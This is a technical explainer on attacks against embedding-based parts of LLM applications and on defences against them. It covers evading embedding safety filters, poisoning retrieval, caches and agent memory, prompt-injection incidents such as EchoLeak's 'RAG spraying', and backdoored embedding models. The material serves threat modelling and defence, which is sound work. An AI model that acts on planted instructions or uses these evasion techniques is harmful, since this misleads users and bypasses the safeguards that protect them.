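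*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 full-text moderation models but did not test embedding filters. WildGuard, one of the most accurate, wrongly flagged 23 percent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 7 percent of these prompts but was less accurate on the other tests. Several models also made many confident errors, and some did worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt.

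Embedding filters aren't always much faster than trained detectors. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source router in which embedding similarity and trained detectors, including one for jailbreaks, all take 10 to 120 milliseconds. Embedding filters have a large speed advantage over moderation models with billions of parameters.

### Which decisions a filter can take alone

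Embeddings are suitable for choosing between a billing assistant and a technical one, because a mistake does little more than make the user repeat a question. Routing by embedding is riskier when the route also determines which safety checks run. Liu and colleagues' router lets operators set different checks for each route, so programming requests can skip the personal-data check that customer-service requests undergo. A customer-service request misrouted to programming would then skip that check too. The router detects jailbreaks separately from topic, so an operator can require jailbreak detection on every route.

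An embedding filter can reasonably block a prompt by itself when the prompt very closely matches a known attack, at least if a wrongly blocked user can rephrase or appeal. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that a prompt is safe, because new attacks and reworded old ones may not resemble any stored attack. The filter therefore shouldn't be the only component that clears prompts when a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

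How the operator combines two filters matters for the same reason. Suppose an embedding filter catches 95 percent of harmful prompts, a full-text model catches 90 percent, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Ordinary harmful prompts caught | Prompts designed to fool the embedding filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| The full-text model checks only what the embedding filter flags | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% | 0% |
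| The embedding filter blocks what it flags, and the full-text model checks the rest | 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5% | 90% |

The first arrangement saves money because most harmless prompts never reach the slower model, and it also reduces false alarms. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* recommends a similar design, in which only requests flagged as unsafe go on to the second stage. In the second arrangement, almost all traffic needs the slower check, so the embedding filter saves very little money.

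Embedding filters are useful against abuse whose harm grows with the number of messages that get through, such as spam in a comment section. Stopping 95 percent of it is a large improvement, even if a few determined people evade the filter. Much abuse consists of copied prompts, and a cheap check on every message is better than an expensive one that the operator can't afford to run. An embedding filter is not enough when a single success can cause serious harm, for example when a request could lead an agent to transfer money or a model to give instructions for making a weapon, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to find only one prompt that the filter misses.

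## How to threat-model an embedding component

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they could do it and whom it would harm. One embedding model can serve several parts of the same product, and a mistake that costs one part a few cents can endanger someone in another. It therefore helps to ask six questions about each part separately:

1. Who can write text that the system embeds?
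2. What decision does the similarity score drive?
3. Which error does harm, and to whom?
4. What does the attacker know, and what can they observe?
5. How long does the effect last?
6. What checks come after the score?

### Who can write, and what the score decides

Many people without an account on a vector database can still put text into it. Anyone who asks a question may add an entry to a shared cache, and a user who reports an abusive message may be adding an example to a filter. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes a related warning from OWASP, a security non-profit, about "text planted in a low-privilege but trusted channel", such as a support ticket or a feedback form. A language model that later reads the ticket may act on it with the permissions of the employee it is working for.

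Rules about who can read a document don't solve this problem. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, an article on a Taiwanese developer site, tested a database shared by two invented companies, Alpha and Beta. The test question was how many days a customer has to request a refund.

| Document | Refund period | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha's approved policy | 30 days | 0.72 |
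| Unapproved text in Alpha's own collection | 180 days | 0.78 |
| Beta's policy | 365 days | 0.80 |

When the search covered both Alpha's approved policy and Beta's policy, Beta's ranked first. Restricting the search to Alpha's documents removed Beta's policy from the results. But it didn't exclude the unapproved text, which was in Alpha's collection and outranked the approved policy. This test used one question and hand-written documents, so it shows how the failure happens but doesn't measure how often it does.

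The second question often has more than one answer, because systems reuse vectors. Suppose a site embeds each uploaded document once, then uses the vector both to remove duplicates and to answer searches. A false duplicate match could delete a genuine document that resembles one already stored, and an attacker could cause this on purpose by uploading a similar document first. Missed matches would let in many reworded copies, which could fill the top k results of a search. A stricter duplicate threshold makes wrongful deletion less likely but lets in more reworded copies.

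It also matters whether the attack is meant to change the attacker's own results or other people's. Someone trying to get past a filter sees the result at once and can try again. Someone who plants a document or a cache entry wants it to reach other people, but can often test whether it will by asking the question those people are likely to ask. Victims of a missed match in search are the least able to notice the attack, since they can't tell that a warning, for example, is missing from their results.

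### Does a secret embedding model give protection?

An attacker who can't run the embedding model can't calculate where a text's vector will fall, so an operator might conclude that the system is safe if outsiders don't know which model it uses or can't download the weights.

Hiding the embedding model protects against some attacks. In the retrieval experiments described earlier, nonsense passages made for one model almost never worked on another, so hiding the model can make an attack of this kind almost certain to fail when it would otherwise have been almost certain to succeed.

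Huang and colleagues showed in tests that someone who knows the query can write a fluent false answer that ranks first on a model, without ever having had access to that model. Queries crafted to poison a cache also transferred between models fairly often.

The choice of embedding model is also a weak secret. If an operator has picked one of 16 popular models, the choice provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits of secrecy, while an ordinary encryption key has 128 or more. Product documentation or an error message may reveal the model's name. An operator can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing an embedding model is slow and costly.

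Using a proprietary model doesn't necessarily hide it from attackers. Anyone with an account can buy vectors from the same service and learn exactly where the model puts a given text. They lack only the weights, which would let them efficiently calculate which change to make to the text next.

Attackers may be able to build a substitute for commercial models too. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), Tamber, Xian and Lin bought vectors from OpenAI and Cohere, trained their own models to reproduce them, and matched the commercial models' search quality for under $300. A copy that searches equally well must place ordinary text much as the original does. It might still place nonsense text differently, so matching search quality doesn't show that every attack developed on the copy would work on the original.

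#### What the system gives away

Most attackers don't see the full embedding vector, but even a little information helps them. A similarity score between 0 and 1, shown to three decimal places, has 1,001 possible values, so it carries up to about 10 bits. A message that the filter has blocked a prompt carries at most one bit. An attacker can collect many of these responses if the operator doesn't limit attempts.

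Attackers can use the scores a filter returns to learn how to evade it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records an early example. In 2019, researchers found that Proofpoint's email filter was writing its scores into message headers. They used these scores to train an imitation of the filter, then studied the imitation to find out what made an email look harmless. Proofpoint's filter didn't compare embeddings, but an embedding filter that returns its scores would have the same weakness.

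Response times can reveal information even when the system hides every score. A cached answer usually arrives much faster than one a language model has to write, so a user can often tell a cache hit from a miss. Eric adds that the number of results, or a gap where the software has removed results, can reveal that a protected document exists. The risk extends beyond semantic caches. Wu and colleagues, whose customer-service test appeared earlier, also examined prefix caches, which reuse a model's computations when two prompts begin with the same text.

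Prefix caching has exposed part of an embedding model's design. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues timed commercial AI services and found that OpenAI's embedding service was faster when a text began like an earlier one. They inferred that each token in OpenAI's model takes in information only from the tokens before it, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. If tokens also took in information from later ones, the computation for the beginning would depend on what follows, and the service couldn't reuse it for a text with a different ending.

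#### A shared geometry

Vectors from different embedding models may be easier to relate to one another than their different coordinates suggest. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator that converts one model's vectors into another's. They did this without using any text embedded by both models, and without needing to run the model that had produced the unknown vectors. The translator worked because the two models arranged texts in similar patterns, much as two unlabelled maps of the same country can be aligned by their coastlines. At best, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the target model's own vectors for the same texts, an angle of about 23 degrees.

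This matters most if someone steals a vector database without knowing which model produced it. The thief could translate the vectors into the space of a familiar model and infer what the documents are about. (Recovering the text itself is a separate privacy problem: Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, confirmed that an existing method can reconstruct many short texts from their vectors, though it does worse on longer ones.)

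The result is only suggestive for attacks with crafted text. The translator needs a large sample of the unknown model's vectors, which an outside user of a chatbot doesn't have. It also learned from ordinary text, while nonsense passages depend on a single model's peculiarities, which a pattern shared across models leaves out. The finding still fits Li, Cao and colleagues' explanation of why one added string could hide documents from several models.

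Keeping the model secret hinders attackers most when outsiders can't buy or download it, the system returns no scores, and the attack depends on nonsense text. A private model that a company has fine-tuned itself comes closest to this case. But if the company started from a public model, some attacks may still carry over from it. Song and colleagues' nonsense replies, for example, carried over between models with the same pretrained origin. An operator can reasonably keep the model's name private, but shouldn't count that as a safeguard for users.

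### Tampered model files

Keeping an embedding model secret gives no protection if the attacker supplied it. An operator who downloads an open model trusts its developer, the site that hosts it and anyone who can change the file in between.

One risk is that loading the model file may run code, since some older file formats can contain instructions that the computer carries out. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that had escaped the site's scanner because their files were deliberately malformed. Some embedding models also come with their own code, which the operator has to allow to run. This kind of attack takes over the computer and has nothing to do with the vectors the model produces.

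The other danger is in the weights. An attacker can train a model to behave normally on almost all text but to place texts with a certain feature, called a trigger, wherever the attacker wants. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long et al., 2024) demonstrated this with a search model that worked normally on standard questions but returned planted passages when a question contained grammatical mistakes. Users could trigger the attack unknowingly, and an operator who tested the model only on well-written questions would have seen nothing wrong.

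A file format that can't contain code prevents a model file from running malicious code when it is loaded, but the model's weights could still make it misbehave. Comparing the file's checksum (a short number computed from its contents) with the developer's published value shows that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the developer was honest or that the training data was clean.

A developer's name doesn't reliably identify who published a model. In September 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed that when a developer deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could sometimes register the same name and publish a different model under it. Software that downloaded models by name alone would then fetch the new one. They demonstrated this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. A replacement embedding model might produce vectors that don't match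 the stored ones, which the operator would notice quickly, but a slightly altered copy of the original would give no such warning.

### How long the effect lasts and what comes after

A filter's decision to block or allow a prompt usually matters for one conversation, while a planted memory can last indefinitely. OWASP's separate list for agents covers poisoned memory and context in its sixth entry, ASI06. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026) describes the delay between cause and effect as a defining feature of this attack, since an unrelated request may retrieve the planted note weeks later. Investigators therefore won't find the attacker if they look only at the conversation in which the agent misbehaved.

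Deleting the planted text may not end its effect. In an earlier experiment, Eric withdrew a contaminated document but didn't rebuild the searchable collection built from it, and the language model kept reading the old content. Answers that the model wrote while the document was there can also survive in a cache, in an agent's notes or in a summary that the system has embedded. A threat model should therefore record the effect's duration as the time until the last copy is gone.

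The components that act after the score matter as much as the score itself, but they protect users only if they receive the information needed to find the mistake. For example, a reranker never receives a passage that the first search left out, and a language model may have no source to check a company policy against. A second embedding filter built on the same model may repeat the first one's error, so it adds less protection than its accuracy when tested alone would suggest. Staff can use logs to clean up afterwards, but logs don't prevent the first harm.

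### What the public frameworks cover

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, security teams use OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications as a checklist for threat modelling. The list's 2025 edition added a separate entry for embeddings, ranked eighth.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists five risks: unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, recovery of text from vectors, poisoned data, and unwanted changes in a model's behaviour once it uses retrieved text. Its example of poisoning is a résumé with white-on-white text that tells a recruitment system to recommend the candidate. The system retrieves the résumé when a recruiter asks about that candidate, so the attacker doesn't need to manipulate similarity scores. The entry mostly covers protecting the contents of a vector database and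 has little on how the geometry of the embedding space can fail.

OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) moved its entry on embeddings down to ninth. The entry's scope also seems to have changed. Three of the risks that Eric lists from the new text have no counterpart among the five from 2025: jamming a search so that it gives no useful answer, working out whether a particular document is in the collection, and poisoning semantic caches or duplicate checks. The new entry also treats the embedding layer as a trust boundary, a point where the application should stop assuming that its input is safe. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, nevertheless describes the entry's scope as unchanged.

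Neither version of the list includes missed matches as a risk. Jamming comes closest, because it prevents a user from getting an answer that the collection contains. But it works by getting a blocker document retrieved, which is a false match. A team that used the list as its checklist would test whether an attacker can get documents into the results, but might never test whether one can keep relevant documents out.

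MITRE ATLAS and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, cover more kinds of AI. Both include evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model fails to recognise it. The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle, so it is useful for the fourth question above.

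| Framework | Most relevant coverage | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 entry | Access, leaks, recovery of text, poisoned data | Not named |
| OWASP, 2026 entry | The same, with jamming and poisoned caches and duplicate checks | Not named among its listed risks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poisoned collections, content crafted for retrieval, compromised supply chains, evasion | Filters and classifiers only, as evasion |
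| NIST taxonomy | Evasion, poisoning, privacy, supply chains, prompt injection | Filters and classifiers only, as evasion |

Evasion usually means getting a classifier to mislabel an input, as when a reworded prompt gets past an embedding filter. The term fits less well when an edit to a page makes a warning drop out of search results, since no classifier has mislabeled the warning. Teams therefore have to add that case to their threat model themselves.

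The fall from eighth to ninth place is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk. According to Invicti, three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote by practitioners and one quarter from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Such databases mainly record faults in particular products. If an embedding model gives a false document a high score because it resembles the question, the software is working as designed and there may be no fault to record. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone, but OWASP kept it first.

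### What has happened outside laboratories

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 describe real attempts to influence AI systems with planted text. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button sent the reader's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies but didn't establish how many of these attempts changed later answers. The reader's click delivered the instructions to the assistant, so the companies didn't need to manipulate an embedding.

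Propaganda sites may have had a similar effect on a larger scale. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda 33 percent of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025), which used different questions and chatbots, found that 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation and 8 percent cited the network. It concluded that the citations appeared mainly where better sources had published little. A planted document also has the least competition in a ranking on such topics. Neither investigation found text crafted to exploit an embedding model.

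Of these cases, the closest to an attack on embeddings was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security demonstrated on the live product and described in June 2025. An email from a stranger could make the assistant leak an employee's data, but Copilot first had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. The researchers therefore wrote text that touched on many common office subjects, a technique they called "RAG spraying". They deliberately targeted a similarity search, but they used ordinary language and didn't calculate vectors. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected.

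Vendors' figures need more care. Vectorize, which sells memory software for agents, cites success rates of 80 to over 99 percent for memory poisoning. Those rates come from academic experiments and don't measure how often anyone has attacked a working product. The warnings in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) come from the security company Forcepoint and a threat analyst at another vendor. The analyst's statement that a false fact may be "recalled and acted on weeks later" describes the mechanism accurately but doesn't report an incident.

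All of these cases involved planted text, and none involved text optimised against an embedding model. Attackers may not have needed to optimise, because a plausible answer to a likely question already ranks well. Optimised attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since a nonsense passage in a large collection is easy to mistake for a formatting error and few operators would think to measure its similarity to their users' questions. A threat model should treat planting fluent text as something people already do, and optimising text as something researchers have shown to be possible.

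### A worked example

Suppose a charity runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Pharmacists wrote its leaflets, and members of the public can upload notes and edit shared pages about living with a condition. An embedding filter first compares each question with examples of dangerous requests, such as how to misuse a medicine, and blocks close matches. If the question passes, the software looks for a similar question in a cache that all users share. If it finds none, it retrieves five passages from the leaflets and the public pages, and a language model writes an answer, which the software adds to the cache.

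| Entry point | Writer | Decision | Error | Harm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded note | Anyone | Ranking: which five passages the model reads | False match | A reader gets a false dose | The language model, if leaflets with the right dose are also among the five |
| Shared page | Any registered user | Ranking | Missed match after an edit | A reader never sees a warning about combining two medicines | None, unless another page has the same warning |
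| Question, through the cache | Anyone who asks | Threshold: reuse an answer or write a new one | False match | A reader gets the answer to a different question | None until the entry expires |
| Question, through the filter | The person asking | Threshold: block or allow | Missed match | A dangerous request reaches the model | The model may refuse |
| Question, through the filter | An anxious parent | Threshold | False match | The parent gets no advice about an accidental overdose | An emergency number on the page, if there is one |
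| Reported questions that become filter examples | Anyone who files a report | Threshold | False match | The filter blocks harmless questions on a whole subject | Staff who review reports |
| Embedding model file | The developer, or whoever controls the download | All of the above | Either | Depends on the trigger | Few, because every part uses the same model |

The cache row deserves attention first because its errors reach other people, nothing checks them afterwards, and they don't require an attacker. For example, the earlier pair of opposite questions about painkillers in pregnancy could match during normal use. The missed warning in the second row is harder to cause on purpose, since the best published attack on unknown models lowered recall only modestly. But a missed warning has no dependable fallback either, and the charity would probably learn of it only from someone who had been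 harmed.

In the table, a miss by the filter is less serious because the language model may still refuse the request. The filter does more damage when it blocks the parent. A charity that judged the filter only by the share of dangerous requests it caught would be tempted to lower the threshold, which would block more legitimate requests like the parent's.

The rows also affect one another. Suppose an attacker uploads a note that gives a false dose for a medicine. When another user asks about the medicine, the model repeats the dose and the cache stores the answer. Restricting whose questions can add entries to the cache wouldn't have prevented this, because the attacker never had to ask one.

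The system may also keep giving out the false dose after staff delete the note. Suppose staff delete it after three days, the software removes deleted text from the search index only during a rebuild every seven days, and each cached answer expires six days after the model writes it. In the worst case, the note stays searchable until day 10, and an answer written that day stays in the cache until day 16. If 40 people a day ask about the medicine, up to 640 could read the false dose.

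Hiding the embedding model would give little protection here, because the uploader can write a fluent note that answers a common question, then ask the assistant that question and read the reply. The uploader could probably also infer from an immediate reply that the answer is cached and will be served to other people.

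## Making the embedding model and its inputs harder to exploit

Operators who know where a wrong match would do harm can try to make it harder for attackers to cause one. They can train the embedding model to resist manipulation, screen the texts and vectors that enter the system, or choose a different kind of model.

A defence has empirical robustness if it withstands the attacks that people have tried on it. It has certified robustness if someone has proved that no attack of a specified kind can succeed. If f(x) is the system's decision about a text x, and S(x) is a specified set of altered versions of x, the proof has to establish that

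f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

Testing covers only some of the texts in S(x), so it can miss a successful attack. A proof covers all of them but gives no protection against texts outside S(x).

Testing a defence provides only weak evidence that it works unless the attack is adaptive, meaning that its designer knew about the defence. A filter may catch every planted passage from an older experiment only because the passages' writers had no filter to evade. Attackers who notice a filter will change their text, so a fair test lets the simulated attacker do the same.

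### Training on manipulated text

Adversarial training shows a model manipulated texts during training and penalises it for being fooled. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied it to an embedding model, a reranker and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. For most kinds of manipulation, the method works like this:

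1. Take a query with one correct passage and seven wrong ones, as in ordinary contrastive training.
2. Make a slightly altered copy of each passage, for example by misspelling a word or inserting an unrelated sentence.
3. Score the original and the copy against the query.
4. Add a penalty if the copy scores higher.
5. Adjust the model to reduce the ordinary loss and the penalty together.

If d is the original passage and d′ the altered copy, the penalty is

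w × max(0, s(q, d′) − s(q, d))²

where w sets its strength. If the original scores 0.30 and the copy 0.50, the penalty is 0.04w. If the copy scores 0.30 or less, there is no penalty. The reasoning is that misspelling a passage or adding irrelevant text can't make it a better answer, so its score should never rise.

When they inserted the query itself into a wrong passage, they penalized the model if that passage outscored the correct one. They also shifted the token vectors slightly in whatever direction most increased the loss, without changing any words, and trained the model on the result as well.

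To test the embedding model, they edited irrelevant passages to make them rank first among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. The edits were typos, replacements chosen by HotFlip (which uses the model's gradients), or plausible words suggested by a language model. The table gives the average number of edits needed, counting a failed attack as 512, the most they allowed. It also shows how often adding an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score, and how often inserting the query put an irrelevant passage first. Search quality is scored from 0 to 100.

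| Training | Typos needed | HotFlip edits needed | Plausible words needed | Unrelated sentence works (%) | Inserted query works (%) | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63 | 16 | 34 | 31.2 | 4.3 | 57.0 |
| On typos | 161 | 20 | 39 | 29.5 | 3.5 | 57.4 |
| On HotFlip edits | 66 | 18 | 35 | 30.2 | 3.7 | 56.8 |
| On shifted token vectors | 80 | 17 | 36 | 28.2 | 4.0 | 58.1 |
| On inserted text | 64 | 16 | 34 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 57.0 |
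| On all four | 163 | 24 | 44 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 57.7 |

Combined training made inserted text about a third as effective but did much less against edits. HotFlip and the plausible words still succeeded every time, and typos succeeded 93.5 percent of the time. Needing 24 edits instead of 16 is a small obstacle for an attacker who automates them. Tamber and colleagues warn that testing with a smaller search budget makes adversarial training look much more protective than it is.

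The column for plausible words best measures transfer to unseen attacks, because none of the models had trained on that attack. Combined training raised the number of words needed by about 30 percent. Training against edits gave little resistance to inserted text, and vice versa. In the reranker, training on inserted text alone made HotFlip slightly easier, reducing the edits needed from 62 to 52.

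Combined training helped the reranker more. It cut the success rate of unrelated sentences from 21.1 to 0.3 percent and of inserted queries from 3.1 to less than 0.1 percent, but HotFlip still succeeded 94.5 percent of the time.

Combined training slightly improved ordinary search quality, from 57.0 to 57.7 for the embedding model and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. However, it lowered the reward models' average accuracy from 63.3 to 62.9 percent, and training on HotFlip edits alone lowered the embedding model's search quality by 0.2. Search quality fell much more, by 8 to 40 percent, in the earlier experiment that trained models to separate sentences differing by a negation or a swapped role. The penalty used here is less likely to conflict with topical search because it only stops damaged text from gaining a higher score. Combined training of the embedding model took about 20 hours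 on one high-end graphics processor, not counting the time needed to embed the collection again.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, whose attack searches among vectors instead of swapping words, generated 7,000 adversarial documents and used them as negatives to train SimLM further. Their attack's success rate fell by an average of 7.9 percent relative to its original value, which would lower a rate of 42 percent to about 39 percent. Search quality rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and tested the retrained model only against their own attack.

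Fluent false answers would probably still get through after such training, since they really are relevant to the question.

### Filters for odd text and long vectors

Many planted passages contain nonsense, so an operator can screen incoming text with a language model and reject whatever the model finds too improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

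where p is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a perplexity filter on the E5 embedding model against GASLITE passages aimed at a topic. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so the filter rejected no genuine text. It worked well against the original GASLITE passages. They then made several adaptive versions of the attack, all of which kept most of their success despite the filter.

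An attack can also pass a fluency filter without being designed to. On Quora, a collection of short questions, a filter could easily distinguish HotFlip's documents from genuine text but had trouble with the more natural documents from Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues' attack. Fluent lies written by a language model should be even harder to filter this way.

A second filter checks the length of each vector, which helps only when the model compares vectors by dot product. In the earlier Contriever example, a very long planted vector needed a cosine of only 0.16 to match the score of an ordinary passage with a cosine of 0.80. If the operator rejects vectors longer than 2, the attacker needs a cosine of 0.68, which is much harder to achieve.

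Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter on vector length with Contriever-MS, using a cut-off that spared every genuine passage. The filter caught the original attack. An adaptive version with shorter vectors still put a planted passage in the top ten for 9.6 percent of unseen queries on the chosen topics, while older methods scored about zero. Shortening the vectors made the attack less successful, so the filter does limit attackers, but Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that attackers could improve on the 9.6 percent.

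### What screening costs

A filter that rejects no genuine text has to tolerate the strangest genuine passage in the collection. A parts list or a badly scanned page may have a very high perplexity, and an attacker can then plant anything less strange. A stricter cut-off catches more, but planted passages are so rare that even a small error rate removes far more genuine text. With ten planted passages among 8.8 million and a false-positive rate of 1 percent,

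genuine passages removed = 0.01 × 8,800,000 = 88,000

Even if the filter catches all ten planted passages, only about one in 8,800 of the passages it removes is planted. Reviewing every removed passage for one minute would take almost 1,500 hours. To remove no more genuine passages than planted ones, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about one in 880,000.

The passages a fluency filter wrongly removes would also mostly be tables, product codes, unusual names and poorly written posts, and some of these may be the only source for an answer. Screening is more practical for new text from people the operator doesn't know. If 1,000 such documents arrive each day, the same error rate produces ten false alarms, which one person can check.

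### Looking for hubs

An operator can also look for planted hubs. The free tool presented in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, from the technology company Cisco, runs about 10,000 queries, retrieves 20 results for each, and gives every document a rate h that counts high positions more. It then measures how unusual that rate is, using, up to a constant factor,

z = (h − median) / MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the rates from their own median. An ordinary average would be less reliable because a few extreme hubs would inflate it. The tool also checks whether a document appears for unrelated subjects and whether it keeps appearing after small random changes to the queries.

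In a test on 5,005 financial texts, the five highest-scoring documents were the five planted hubs. In two image collections of similar size, the top ten alerts included nine of the ten planted hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. However, the researchers made these hubs by optimising vectors directly, so the results may not hold for attackers who can submit only text.

The tool did worse when planted hubs targeted a single topic. In a test with ten such hubs and 15 harmless general ones, all ten alerts were for harmless ones. When the researchers restricted the queries to the targeted topic, the tool found every planted hub. But an operator doesn't know which topic is targeted and would have to check them all. With 50 topics and ten alerts each, that would mean reviewing 500 documents.

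To see how many false alarms the tool would raise, the researchers scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. Every passage scored below 10, whereas planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. They suggest investigating anything above 10. But those hubs were planted in collections of about 5,000 items, not among the million passages. In a scan that size, a passage appears only 0.2 times on average, so one written for a single question might never appear. The researchers also left testing against attackers who know about the detector for future work.

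In Cisco's announcement of the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning any flagged document for malicious content. They write that part of a Cisco security product is built on the tool, so the company has a commercial interest in the threat. Their examples of real incidents include GeminiJack, in which a shared document with hidden instructions made Google's Gemini leak private emails. They give no evidence that the document was a hub, and a hub detector might well have missed it.

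### What a certificate can guarantee

Most certificates for text cover word substitutions. *S-GBT* (2026), a typical example for classifiers, gives each word a list of substitutes with similar word vectors, and S(x) contains every sentence these substitutes can produce. *CluCERT* (2025) similarly uses synonym substitution to certify classifications by large language models.

Search needs a different guarantee, because a document's rank depends on its competitors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, called a ranking certified if no document outside the top K could enter it through synonym substitutions. Their method makes many copies of each document, replaces words at random with synonyms, and averages the copies' scores. Swapping a word for a synonym changes only some of the copies that this process can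 produce, so the average can't move far. If f̄(q, d) is the average score, between 0 and 1, then for every version d′ with substituted words

f̄(q, d′) ≤ f̄(q, d) + o, where o = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_M

Here oᵢ is the smallest overlap between the replacement list for word i and the lists for its synonyms. The ranking is certified if the K-th document's score exceeds the next one's by more than the largest o among the documents below it. The bound weakens quickly as texts get longer. With overlaps of 0.99, ten replaceable words give o ≈ 0.10, while 58 replaceable words, the average length of an MS MARCO passage, give o ≈ 0.44.

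Of the three rankers tested, BERT did best. The method could certify its first result for 14 percent of queries on passages and 15.5 percent on longer documents, and its top ten results for 9.5 and 3 percent. Ordinary ranking quality on the longer documents fell by 18 percent. BERT read the query and document together, as a reranker does. Applying the method to embedding search on MS MARCO, with the 1,000 copies per document used in the tests, would mean computing 8.8 billion embeddings. The certificate covers only altered versions of documents already in the ranking, so it does not protect against newly planted passages.

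*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* takes a more direct approach to embeddings. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) starts from a fixed list of paraphrases of a text x and finds R, the largest distance between x's vector and any paraphrase's. For vectors of length one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|E(x)·d − E(x′)·d| ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ × ‖d‖ ≤ R

for every listed paraphrase x′ and every stored vector d. If a score clears the threshold by more than R, replacing x with any listed paraphrase leaves the decision unchanged.

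The guarantee is correct but often too weak to use. In a cache with a threshold of 0.9, a score can exceed the threshold by at most 0.1, so R has to be below 0.1. Every paraphrase would then need a cosine similarity above 0.995 to the original, and many good paraphrases score lower. An attacker can also use a wording that isn't on the list.

A useful embedding should move further when the meaning changes than when only the wording does. The paper tested this on 209 questions, each with 25 paraphrases and 15 edits that changed the meaning. GPT-5 wrote them and three other language models checked them. A model passed on a question only if every edit that changed the meaning was further from the original than every paraphrase. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large passed on 30 percent of the questions and an open MPNet model on 20 percent. Paraphrasing a question also changed which documents were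 in the top ten more than 80 percent of the time, with no attacker involved.

These results help explain why nobody has certified a system against all changes that preserve meaning. A proof needs an exact definition of S(x), and no one has one for the set of all texts that mean the same as x. Lists of substitute words are exact, but they leave out most paraphrases. They can also include words that change the meaning, since "increase" and "decrease" appear in similar contexts and can have similar word vectors. A certificate for such a list could guarantee that the system makes the same decision when it should make a different one. The paraphrases in the previous method have the same problem, because the proof assumes they are faithful.

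*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies the robustness of searches that match an image to a caption, but it holds the captions' embeddings fixed, so its guarantee doesn't cover changes to the text.

### Choosing a different design

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so an unusually long vector gains no advantage. Cosine is a sensible choice for a new system, but its benefit is uncertain. Ben-Tov and Sharif found dot-product models more vulnerable overall, yet GASLITE still took first place for every known query on the cosine models. They compared different models instead of retraining one model with each measure, and even their two MPNet models, one for each measure, differ in how they combine token vectors. Switching an existing dot-product model to cosine could also make its search worse if the model stores useful information in vector length.

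Another option is to keep a separate vector for each token. ColBERTv2 does this, and it computes a score by finding the best match in the document for each token of the query and adding up the results:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ·dⱼ

where qᵢ and dⱼ are the token vectors. A decisive word is then less likely to disappear in an average, though the operator has to store many vectors for each passage. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested ColBERTv2 with documents they had made to fool SimLM. These documents generally succeeded more often on ColBERTv2 than on DPR, an older model with one vector per text. Token vectors therefore didn't provide better protection in this test, but the researchers didn't design any documents to attack ColBERTv2 itself, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against a direct attack.

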